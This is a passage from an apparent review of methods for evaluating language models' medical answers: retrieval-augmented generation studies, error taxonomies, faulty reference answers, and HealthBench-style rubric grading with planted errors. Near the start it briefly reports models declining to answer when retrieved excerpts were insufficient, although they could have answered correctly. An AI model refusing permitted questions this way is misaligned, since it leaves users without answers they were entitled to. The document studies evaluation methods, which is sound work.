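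Retrieved documents made some answers worse partly because they didn't always cover the question. For example, the excerpts retrieved for a question about which cells HIV mainly infects didn't contain the answer. In such cases, the models were instructed to say so and answer from their own judgement, but they sometimes declined to answer at all, even if they could have answered correctly without the documents.

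The researchers repeated the analysis without the questions for which a model had labeled the excerpts insufficient. Retrieval then improved Llama's answers on the two harder groups of questions and worsened them on the basic ones. It improved MedGemma's answers only on standard questions about patients, and worsened them on both basic questions and complex cases. This fairly estimates what retrieval does when search works, but a doctor can't remove the other questions in advance, so the original result is closer to what a user would get.

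All of these scores came from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with a reference. Four clinicians checked its scoring on nine answers, none of which came from the two models in the retrieval test. On potential harm, GPT-4o rated the answers an average of 1.22 points safer than the clinicians did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Its scores are therefore weak evidence that retrieval didn't affect harm.

### When the documents contain the answer

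The most favourable results come from a study in which the right document was always available. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions based on the German guideline for mouth cancer. Five models answered them with and without passages from that guideline. The reference answers also came from the guideline, so retrieval gave the models passages from the source they were graded against.

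The researchers report three kinds of evidence:

- **Search records**, which involve no judgement of the answers, show that search found the relevant section among its top five passages 92% of the time.
- **An automated judge**, Claude Sonnet 5, found that accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The share of answers with false content fell from 42% to 4%.
- **Three surgeons** found almost the same rise in accuracy, 0.61 points.

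The surgeons weren't supposed to know which answers had used the guideline, and the researchers had deleted the citations that would have revealed this. When asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Length was probably one clue, since answers averaged 264 words with retrieval and 484 without.

This matters because raters who expect retrieval to help may score answers that use it generously. The surgeons agreed closely (ICC 0.965), but they could all have shared this expectation. The automated judge's scores don't rule out this bias, because the researchers checked the judge against the same surgeons. Few other studies test whether masking worked. Kim and colleagues also removed the reference lists before rating. Their experts may still have recognised some answers, but a bias towards retrieval couldn't explain why they rated the answers that used it lower.

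The reported rate of false content also depends on the rater. In an earlier round, the surgeons reported false content in only 1.3% of answers from Mistral Small 3.2 without the guideline, while the automated judge later put the rate at 36%. Yet the surgeons gave those answers an average accuracy of 2.63, between "mostly incorrect" and "partially correct". They presumably applied the false-content label only to invented claims, although the written definition covered any claim that contradicted the reference.

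Even so, a judge's taste in style can't explain a fall from 42% to 4%, and retrieval probably does help with questions that the guideline answers. Other studies with well-matched documents also found gains. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, search found the right drug entry for all 25 questions. Three liver specialists rated GPT-4o highest of all the systems when it used retrieval and lowest when it didn't.

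Search still limited the models' accuracy in the German study. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4.08 for accuracy without the guideline, 4.44 with the passages that search found, and 4.96 when the researchers gave it the correct section directly. Search therefore produced less than half the gain that the correct section did. The judge found no false content when the model had the correct section.

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, however, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed the automated scores by only one or two points. Passages from Yahoo Answers helped about as much as passages from medical textbooks, so the researchers argue that the main problem is how models use evidence. But the textbooks may have done no better because neither source supplied the needed facts. The scores for written answers also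 rely mostly on word overlap, so they could easily miss a corrected dose or a lost warning.

### Stronger models have less to gain

In the German study, retrieval raised Mistral's accuracy, as scored by the automated judge, by 0.94 points. GPT-5's rose by only 0.30, which wasn't statistically significant. GPT-5 started closer to the top of the scale, so it had less room to improve. False content fell sharply for every model, including GPT-5 (from 28% to 4%).

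Kim and colleagues found that retrieval could actually harm strong models. These are the automated scores on the full set of JAMA cases:

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | Modified RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

A strong model has already learned most of what is in the textbooks and articles, so the retrieved passages add little, and an irrelevant one can still make its answer worse. For GPT-5.4, the filter and the better queries mostly reversed the decline in its answers caused by conventional RAG.

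Comparisons between finished products can't show whether this holds in practice, because the products differ in more than retrieval. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, on 620 real questions. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a study in which general models did better than OpenEvidence. Neither result shows how OpenEvidence's underlying model would have answered without the retrieved documents.

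Published cases and exam questions are also an unfavourable test for retrieval, since they mostly cover established knowledge. Even the strongest model can't have learned a hospital's own protocol, a guideline from last month or a patient's record in training. Kim and colleagues expect retrieval to be more useful for questions that depend on such information, but their tests hardly cover them.

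## Why an answer fails to match the reference: model errors and faulty references

An answer can be labeled "not met" because the model reasoned badly, left something out or invented a fact, or because the answer is right and the reference is wrong. The label doesn't show which, so some researchers have had people sort failed answers by cause, and others have had doctors check the references.

### Nine labels for GPT-4's exam mistakes

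In *Beyond Accuracy* (2024), Roy, Khatua and colleagues studied the mistakes that GPT-4, now outdated, made on questions from the US medical licensing exam. In August 2023 they asked it to pick an option, explain the choice and say why the other options were wrong. It picked the wrong option for 919 of the 5,072 questions it answered.

The researchers chose 300 of these answers at random. Through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, they hired 44 people with degrees in medicine, health or biomedical science. Three of them read each answer with the correct option in front of them, highlighted the passages at fault and labelled them:

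| Group | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Sticking with the wrong diagnosis | The model commits to a wrong answer early and doesn't correct it, even if its later reasoning is sound |
| Reasoning | Incorrect or vague conclusion | The facts are right but don't clearly support the chosen option |
| Reasoning | Ignoring missing information | The model answers without something it needs, such as a scan |
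| Knowledge | Non-medical factual error | For example, a mistake in arithmetic |
| Knowledge | Unsupported medical claim | A medical statement is wrong |
| Reading | Misunderstanding the task | For example, the model rejects every option |
| Reading | Hallucination | The model adds a detail about the patient that isn't in the question |
| No error | Reasonable response | The option is wrong, but the explanation has no false facts or flawed reasoning |
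| No error | Cannot pick any category | Something is wrong, but no label fits |

A label counted only if at least two of the three raters chose it, which left 191 of the 300 answers. The most common errors were sticking with the wrong diagnosis, drawing vague conclusions and making unsupported medical claims.

Roy and colleagues report a median agreement of 64% and call it reasonably high, but two raters could reach that score with no label in common. The study's measure, the Jaccard score, also gave credit for labels that both raters left unused. If two raters each choose a different one of the nine labels, they still match on the other seven. By the usual formula they would score 7/11, which is 64%.

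In one published example of "sticking with the wrong diagnosis", GPT-4 answered a question about Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease. The correct option said that the mutated gene is on chromosome 9. GPT-4 had already chosen another option, and it rejected the correct one because the gene is at a particular place on chromosome 9 and so is "not just" on chromosome 9. This reasoning is wrong because a gene at a particular place on a chromosome is still on that chromosome.

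When an answer had this fault along with others, this fault came first 60% of the time and last only 26%. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 commits to an answer and then misstates facts to support it. If so, several false statements in one answer may come from a single early mistake, and correcting them one by one wouldn't fix the cause.

Another label arguably describes a fault in the test. Some exam questions refer to an image that a human candidate would have seen but GPT-4 never received. In one, about a patient with liver disease, GPT-4 wrote that the question was hard to answer without the biopsy picture, then guessed wrong.

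### Why raters found wrong answers reasonable

About 29% of the answers with an agreed label were "reasonable", even though GPT-4 had picked the wrong option every time and the raters knew it. Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that its explanations can convince trained professionals. They may well be right, but each rater had 100 minutes for 20 wrong answers, or five minutes to read a case, five options and an explanation, and the answers averaged 268 words. "Reasonable" was probably also the quickest label to give, because a rater who chose it couldn't add any others.

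The exam may be part of the explanation, because it asks for the best of several options and the second best can be defensible. Two raters objected to the answer key, arguing that another option should be correct or that GPT-4's choice was merely less correct. The raters also came from 17 countries, and doctors trained in different countries learn different guidelines.

A later test suggests that many of these questions were close calls. In January 2024 the researchers put the 919 questions to GPT-4 again, and it got 214 right. Among the questions whose earlier answers had an agreed label, it now chose the correct option for 27 of those that raters had called reasonable, or about half, but for only about 15% of the rest. When two options are almost equally plausible, a model will easily switch between them. Roy and colleagues read these figures as more evidence that GPT-4 was convincing when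 it was wrong, and both explanations could be true.

A written reference can accept a range of answers for close calls, as Ulutaş and Pekmezci's did. Because an exam key can't do this, a careful doctor would accept some of the answers it marks wrong.

### What the 96.3% omission rate is a share of

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models*, sorted a much larger set of failures. They ran ten models on MedBench, a Chinese test of medical language models, between June and December 2024. The abstract gives a total of 42,766 responses, but a table in the paper adds up to about 44,700.

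Three experts sorted the errors by consensus into eight types: omission, hallucination, wrong format, faulty causal reasoning, contradictory or irrelevant content, no answer, completely wrong output, and unprofessional language. Omissions made up 4,723 of the 11,909 errors, or 39.7%. Faulty causal reasoning made up 17.1% and hallucination 16.1%.

The abstract also reports "a staggering 96.3% omission rate in critical reasoning tasks". This is the share of errors that were omissions. The experts found 891 errors on complex reasoning questions and classed 858 of them as omissions. The figure doesn't measure how many answers left something out, or how much of the reference they left out.

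The share varies greatly with the kind of task:

| Task | Errors | Omissions | Most common other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge questions | 3,703 | 44.4% | Hallucination, 23.4% |
| Understanding medical language | 5,784 | 34.3% | Faulty causal reasoning, 22.5% |
| Writing medical text | 1,530 | About 15% | Hallucination, 64.0% |
| Complex reasoning | 891 | 96.3% | All others together, 3.7% |

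It isn't clear how often the models failed on complex reasoning. One table gives 891 as the number of errors on these questions, but another gives 891 as the number of responses, with an average score of 0.72. The two counts also match for each of the other three tasks, so one of the headings is probably wrong.

The omission label is also broad, because an answer gets it for missing any required point. In one published example, the reference lists seven signs of intestinal tuberculosis, and the model's answer covers nearly all of them but leaves out anaemia. An answer that missed six of the seven would get the same label. Complex questions often have several required points, so an answer can easily miss one.

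Other failures can also look like omissions. In one case, a boy had jaundice and his scan showed a hugely widened bile duct. The model diagnosed a blocked duct of unknown cause, but the reference required the diagnosis of a condition present from birth. The experts called this faulty causal reasoning, but the answer also omits that diagnosis.

The example of hallucination is odder because nothing in the answer is obviously invented. Asked to define a severe shortage of a type of white blood cell, the model described the illness at length but never gave the cell count that defines it, so "omission" seems a better fit. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their types overlap. The experts settled each label by consensus, so there is no figure for how often they first disagreed.

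Omission was so far ahead that it was probably still the most common failure in this study. Med-PaLM's answers, however, had inappropriate or incorrect content slightly more often than they left something out.

### Letting raters name the faults

The three raters for *IndoNutriQA* described faults in their own words, so they could report errors that a fixed list of error types might have left out. They wrote 53 notes on 37 of the 50 answers, and the researchers sorted the notes into nine categories. According to the notes, 18 answers had omissions, eight were missing or cut off, and six broke the required format for a nutrition diagnosis.

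The format errors show the value of this method. Indonesian dietitians write a diagnosis as a problem, its etiology (cause), and its signs and symptoms (PES). In some answers, the S stood for "solusi", Indonesian for "solution", instead. The researchers had also used GPT-4o-mini to sort answers into six ready-made error types, none of which covers this mistake.

The raters also found unsupported additions in five answers that GPT-4o-mini had not flagged as hallucinations. In one, the model described a patient as losing weight, although the record contained no earlier weights. GPT-4o-mini gave this kind of answer 4 out of 5 for factuality and 5 for safety. It was unlikely to detect the problem because it was given only the question, the reference and the answer, while the raters also saw the patient's diagnosis and body measurements.

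The notes were optional, which weakens them as evidence. One rater wrote 36 and the other two wrote nine and eight, so about two thirds of the notes come from one person. If that rater cared most about completeness, omissions could top the list for that reason alone. A missing note is also ambiguous, since the rater may have seen no fault or may have seen one and not written it down. The researchers therefore treat their counts as minimums.

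Free notes would work better as a first step. Raters could write them for one batch of answers, and the researchers could turn the notes into a list of categories. Every rater could then check each answer in a new batch against the whole list. This would keep the unexpected categories and let the researchers measure agreement between raters.

### When the reference is wrong

The same three raters could flag a reference answer that they thought was wrong or open to dispute. They flagged three of the 50, or five (10%) if critical notes count. One of these answers was clearly wrong because its shares of carbohydrate, protein and fat didn't add up to 100%. With only 50 answers, the true rate could be from about 3% to 22%. Two of the three raters had also written reference answers for the project, which may have made them more forgiving.

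Nutritionists wrote those references by hand. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, found far more errors in references written by software. The test has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. It checks whether a system can distinguish a patient's current illnesses from past illnesses, illnesses that doctors have ruled out, and relatives' illnesses. A physician had corrected 54 of the software-written reference answers.

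Stinard, an emergency physician, then audited 120 of the questions. Stinard judged each reference twice, once alongside each of two systems' answers, and judged one reference a third time, making 241 judgements. Stinard rated the reference fully correct in 44% of these judgements, wrong in 29.5%, in need of revision in 19.5%, and otherwise less than fully correct in the remaining 7%.

The errors in the references followed patterns. None of the references about changes between hospital stays was fully correct, because the software had confused drugs given in hospital with drugs prescribed for use after discharge. Doctors often write "history of heart failure" when the patient still has this chronic illness, but the software took the phrase to mean that the illness was over. In eight of the 400 questions, the reference attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

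The audit under-sampled questions about ruled-out conditions. They make up 110 of the 400 test questions, but only 10 of the 241 judgements were about them. Weighting each question type by its share of the test gives 46% fully correct instead of 44%, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the result.

These faults had a large effect on the scores. A simple program graded the answers by looking for keywords based on the reference. Of the 240 answers graded by both the program and Stinard, the program failed 97 that Stinard judged more favourably. Stinard traced 63% of those to a faulty reference, so faulty references lowered the grades of about 61 answers, a quarter of those reviewed.

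A faulty reference can also make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model's first draft says that a patient no longer has heart failure, and its revision correctly says that the patient still has it. If the reference makes the same mistake as the draft, a rater who trusts it will label the draft "met" and the revision "reduced and not met".

### How much depends on one reviewer

Stinard's audit especially needs independent review because Stinard also designed the test, built one of the systems it compares, and founded a company that is exploring uses for the technology. Two outside physicians therefore reviewed 100 of the answers and found faults in 61% to 64% of the references. Agreement among the three reviewers about the references, measured by kappa, was 0.62.

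The reviewers agreed much less about the models' answers. Half of the 100 came from a language model working alone, and half from the same model with Stinard's system, which searches the patient's record. This is how many each reviewer judged correct:

| Reviewer | Model alone | With the system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | +36 points |
| Senior outside physician | 24% | 54% | +30 points |
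| Outside resident | 64% | 66% | +2 points |

The system would seem to make almost no difference if only the resident had reviewed the answers, but to more than double the share of correct answers if only Stinard had. An audit by one reviewer can't show whether that reviewer judges more like the resident or more like Stinard.

Stinard accepted the model's answer 59% of the time when the reference was wrong and 46% of the time when the reference was right, and concludes that the faulty references make models look worse than they are. This is plausible, but the reviewers judged each reference with a model's answer next to it, so a convincing answer could also have led them to find fault with a sound reference. To rule that out, someone would have to check the references before seeing any answers.

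### Reviewing only the answers marked wrong

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) took more care over their references. They used the records of 183 patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer, with up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as which breast had the tumour. One oncologist wrote all the reference answers, then wrote them again two months later without seeing the first set. The two versions matched for 1,685 of 1,927 questions (87.4%), and the researchers dropped the rest.

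Repeating the work catches slips, but an oncologist who misunderstands a question may well misunderstand it again. Dropping the mismatches also makes the test easier, because questions that an expert answers inconsistently are likely to be hard or ambiguous. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, matched 95.3% of the remaining references. That is higher than the oncologist's agreement with their own earlier answers, but only the oncologist's figure includes the dropped questions.

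An automatic grader marked 78 of the model's 1,664 answers as incorrect, and an oncologist reviewed them:

| Oncologist's verdict | Answers | Share of the 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after all | 15 | 19% |
| Clinically insignificant error | 15 | 19% |
| Clinically significant error | 48 | 62% |

Nearly one in five of the 78 answers marked "not met" had not actually failed. Either the grader had misread the answer or the reference was wrong, and the published totals don't separate the two causes. A plain count of "not met" would have treated all 78 answers alike.

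The 48 significant errors are 2.9% of all the answers, but the true rate could be higher because the oncologist didn't give the same review to the 1,586 answers that the grader had passed. Reviewing only the failures can raise a model's score but not lower it. If the grader had wrongly passed 3% of those answers, there would be about 48 more errors, although not all would be clinically significant.

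A random sample of the passed answers would help settle this. If an oncologist checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate among all the passed answers would very probably be below 1%. The researchers reviewed 38 cases in which the model seemed to answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly. In 16 of them, the wrong answer contained a clinically significant error. But reviewing such cases can't reveal mistakes that the model made with both wordings and the grader missed.

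The line between significant and insignificant errors is probably the least certain part of the result. When *IndoNutriQA*'s raters scored the same 50 answers, weighted kappa for one pair was 0.78 on factuality but only 0.16 on clinical safety. On the five-point safety scale, the most lenient of the three raters averaged 4.66 and the strictest averaged 2.94. Another oncologist might therefore sort the Finnish errors quite differently, and a second review of the 78 answers to check this would not take long.

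## Scoring answers against lists of criteria: HealthBench and planted errors

The Finnish oncologist had to judge how serious each error was after seeing the answers. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians decided this in advance. They listed what a good answer to each conversation should and shouldn't contain, and gave each item points. Many newer medical tests use the same method. Its main weakness is that nobody can list every possible mistake.

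### How the points work

HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples. An answer gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. In the 3,611 questions they selected, a typical list had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid.

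The score for one answer is:

score = points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points

"Meeting" a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes, so a bad enough answer scores below zero. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, but it cannot fall below 0.

Suppose the list for the earlier anaphylaxis question gave 7 points for adrenaline, 5 for the emergency call and 3 for observation afterwards, and took away 8 for a dangerous dose. The most an answer could earn is 15:

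| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps, correct dose | 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 | 100% |
| Everything except adrenaline | 5 + 3 = 8 | 53% |
| All three steps, ten times the correct dose | 15 − 8 = 7 | 47% |
| Adrenaline at the correct dose and nothing else | 7 | 47% |
| All three steps, but a second dose after 30 minutes instead of five | 15 | 100% |

The three answers in the middle have almost the same score, but one omits the treatment, one could poison the patient, and one doesn't say to call an ambulance.

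Which answer counts as better also depends on the points. If the penalty for the dose were 6 instead of 8, the overdose answer would score 60%, higher than the answer without adrenaline. If a model revised the answer without adrenaline into the overdose answer, that small change in the penalty would move the revision from "reduced and not met" to "improved but not met".

The last answer gets full marks because no criterion mentions the timing of the second dose.

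An overall score can hide a difference between accuracy and completeness. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, but 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness. Where physicians had listed a specific false or harmful claim to watch for, 22.2% of the overviews made that claim.

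### The automatic grader and the physicians

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, grades whether each answer meets the criteria, one criterion at a time. To check these grades, OpenAI had physicians judge some of the same answers on 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed the physicians' 60,896 judgements. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, which makes kappa roughly 0.37. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and GPT-4.1. These figures are lower than the raw agreement of 77.5%, presumably because OpenAI's measure gives more weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts.

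Macro-F1 is a measure of this kind. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, however rare either is. On a sample of 3,000 judgements, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 among the physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports nearly the same result for another grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

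This level of agreement doesn't mean the models are better judges than doctors. A grader that always sided with the majority would agree with the average physician more often than two physicians agree with each other, even if the majority was wrong.

The physicians' verdicts also cover only the general criteria, which are probably the hardest to agree on. When researchers had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same answers, their verdicts matched 70.7% of the time on general criteria and 85.4% on all criteria together. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted part of HealthBench for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and had pairs of physicians apply whole lists, including the criteria written for a single conversation. The pairs agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement was slightly lower than in OpenAI's data, but kappa was higher because the verdicts were more evenly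 split.

Hisada and colleagues also found that all nine automatic graders they tried matched the final, settled verdicts better than the physicians matched each other. The best grader had an F1 of 0.851, and the physicians had 0.756. But when two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the final verdict. The average physician therefore matched about 88% of the final verdicts, which is no worse than the best grader. (The physicians had an advantage here, since their own votes helped to decide those verdicts.)

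Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they grade, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts. The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. More detail about the patient would probably reduce disagreement a little, but Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of it.

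### Scores since 2025

In a chart of 2025 results from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and o3 scored 59.8%. Scores varied widely with the choice of criteria and conversations. On the hardest conversations, GPT-4o scored 0% and o3 scored 31.6%, while all seven models on the chart scored more than 82% on the consensus criteria.

OpenAI also compared models with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, and that doctors who wrote their own answers scored lowest. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than doctors. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies.

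HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, has 525 tasks based on clinicians' own conversations with a model. They include treatment decisions, paperwork and searches for evidence. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) follows the same procedure. These are some of the published scores:

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
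| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April 2026 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 47.0 |
| Physicians | April 2026 | 43.7 |

The September scores come from OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra, as reported by the software company Vellum. The April scores come from Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, which points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access. A doctor who writes a short, correct reply loses points for everything left out, so the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that most of their advice was wrong.

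Scores from different graders aren't comparable. When Gemma-4-31B replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same model's score on the consensus criteria fell by 6.4 points, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same grader scored them.

Other successors adapt the method to new languages or sources. LiveMedBench takes cases from online consultations and generates the criteria automatically. JHealthBench-L, from November 2026, has 79 conversations in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score on it at 62.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.3% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 57.4%.

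### Planting errors in good answers

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether scores fall when an answer gets worse in a known way. They drew up a list of 13 error types from earlier research and revised it with clinicians. OpenAI's o3 answered the questions. For each answer, two other models identified which error types could apply, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite then planted one error, changing as little else as possible. A program checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that the error could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

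The usual grader for each test then scored the original and the altered answer separately:

| Test | Pairs of answers | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

More than two thirds of the planted errors did not lower the score on HealthBench, and 93% did not lower it on HealthBench Professional. One likely reason is that HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

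Even 31.1% probably overstates how many errors the grader detected, because graders are inconsistent and a verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the error. If most of the 11.2% of increases are noise, about as many of the decreases should be noise too. That would leave roughly 20% of errors that really lowered the score on HealthBench, and 3% on HealthBench Professional. The estimate is rough because some edits may have raised the score by meeting another criterion, as when an answer that wrongly sends everyone to hospital satisfies a criterion about seeking care.

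Twelve reviewers examined 117 altered HealthBench answers to judge whether the errors mattered. Five were doctors, and the rest were medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers judged each answer, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer said the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. The reviewers saw the altered words highlighted, so this figure doesn't measure how easily a doctor would spot the errors.

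The table compares these reviews with the HealthBench scores for seven of the error types. (The others were over-triage, wrong diagnosis, additional diagnosis, overconfidence, overgeneralisation and failure to ask for information.)

| Planted error | Reviews calling it significant | Score fell | Unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advice to wait when the patient needs care | 100% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
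| Wrong treatment | 94.4% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Missed contraindication: a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94.4% | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% |
| Omission of a critical step | 94.4% | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Invented evidence | 50.0% | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

The results for doses and thresholds are the most worrying. Reviewers rated these errors significant in every review, but the score fell for fewer than one in five such errors, and some of those falls must be noise. The review percentages are imprecise because they come from only nine answers per type, but a wrong dose is plainly dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a dose 100 times too high left the score unchanged.

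The score stayed the same for more than half of the omissions, presumably because the deleted step wasn't on the list. This result is more surprising, because a list of required content should make it easy to find what is missing.

The reviewers agreed with each other on 69.2% of the answers. They agreed easily about an answer that recommended aspirin for a child's ear infection, because aspirin can cause a rare but serious illness in children called Reye's syndrome. They disagreed about an answer on hair transplants that supported a correct statistic with an invented study of more than 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought the invented study wouldn't change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to agree to surgery.

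Planted errors are small by design and may differ from the ones models make on their own. The original answers from o3 may also have contained errors, but the comparison depends only on the change between the two versions of an answer. The result also held when two other models planted the errors.

### Could better criteria catch the errors?

A defender of HealthBench could reply that the problem is with these particular lists. Physicians could add more negative criteria, or a general one such as "contains no false statements", which would cover mistakes nobody predicted.

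General criteria are less promising than criteria written for one question. Farrow and colleagues measured how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. Criteria written for one question reached 0.61 and general ones 0.54. A general criterion contains no facts to check the answer against, so the grader has to detect the error using its own knowledge. A stronger grader helps somewhat. On one set of 2,039 pairs, the score fell for 30.8% of errors when GPT-4.1 graded the answers and for 39.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

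A separate experiment, with 490 pairs of right and wrong answers to research questions, also suggests that lists of criteria distinguish right answers from wrong ones mainly through the criteria that name specific facts. When the researchers removed those criteria, the share of ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Negative criteria work better when they name the right kind of error. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each of their 13 error types, the grader detected 90.6% of invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of wrong treatments. However, these criteria specified exactly what to look for. The grader also frequently flagged real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training data ended.

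They also tried checking each claim against a web search, using 380 pairs whose scores had tied. The checker flagged about 78% of the planted errors, including many wrong doses, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked how many of those claims were actually wrong, and if most were false alarms, a doctor would soon learn to ignore the flags.

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that can penalise some errors without anyone having to predict them. It marks each required item as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and averages the marks. In the anaphylaxis example, with the three steps weighted equally, an answer that left out adrenaline would score 2/3 and one that gave a tenfold dose would score 1/3. If the grader could only choose "met" or "not met", both answers would score 2/3.

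Different failures can still produce the same average, since an answer with the correct dose of adrenaline and nothing else would also score 1/3. An error about something not on the list would count only if the grader noticed it under one of two general criteria that the researchers add to every list. The method is still a clear improvement, because it separates omissions from false content without extra work for whoever writes the criteria.

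### What physicians think of the criteria

Hisada and colleagues asked physicians to review the scoring criteria. A language model drafted Japanese versions, and a specialist accepted, rewrote or deleted each one. Two other physicians then independently checked the result and approved 93.6% of 1,020 criteria without comment.

The published figures imply that the two physician reviewers almost never raised the same objection. Of the 65 criteria that at least one of them flagged, they gave the same flag to only one. Different reviewers would probably have flagged different criteria, so approval by two physicians is weak evidence that a criterion has no faults.

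More than a third of the problems the physicians corrected came from the original HealthBench lists. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice, apparently because someone had reversed the sign. Another list both added 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a drug. A list with such errors can make a worse revision look better, as a faulty reference answer can.

Other criteria were correct only in the country they were written for. In one conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, a criterion gave 9 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance on a Brazilian number. After the conversation was translated into Japanese, none of the 54 answers from 18 models met this criterion. 48 of them met it once the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119. This and other corrections raised the score of one unchanged answer by Claude Opus 5.5 from 51% to 84%.

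Such corrections affected the ranking of models much less, leaving it largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.82). Where the conversation itself needed no changes, the grader reversed its verdict on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% of unchanged criteria when it graded them again.

For ConRub-Med, language models wrote the criteria, and the researchers kept only those that three different models had proposed. Two medical experts compared these with a single model's criteria on 17 questions, without knowing which were which. Each expert rated 99.3% of the shared criteria as clinically relevant. For the single model's criteria, the two experts' figures were 86.8% and 86.0%.

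The experts rated each criterion for relevance, medical validity, clarity of scope and repetition, but did not assess whether the list left anything out. Keeping only criteria that three models all produced could easily lead to more omissions, since it would drop a useful warning that only one model produced. The Japanese physicians could add criteria, but the final version has only ten new ones and lacks 18 of the old ones.

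Planted errors lost no points mainly because no criterion covered them, and reviewing the existing criteria is unlikely to reveal what is missing. A better test would be to have physicians mark every error in a set of answers without seeing the criteria, then count how many of those errors the criteria cover. A rater who checks an answer sentence by sentence will at least read a wrong dose, even if no criterion covers it.

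## Rating whole answers or single sentences: the CQA-Eval experiment

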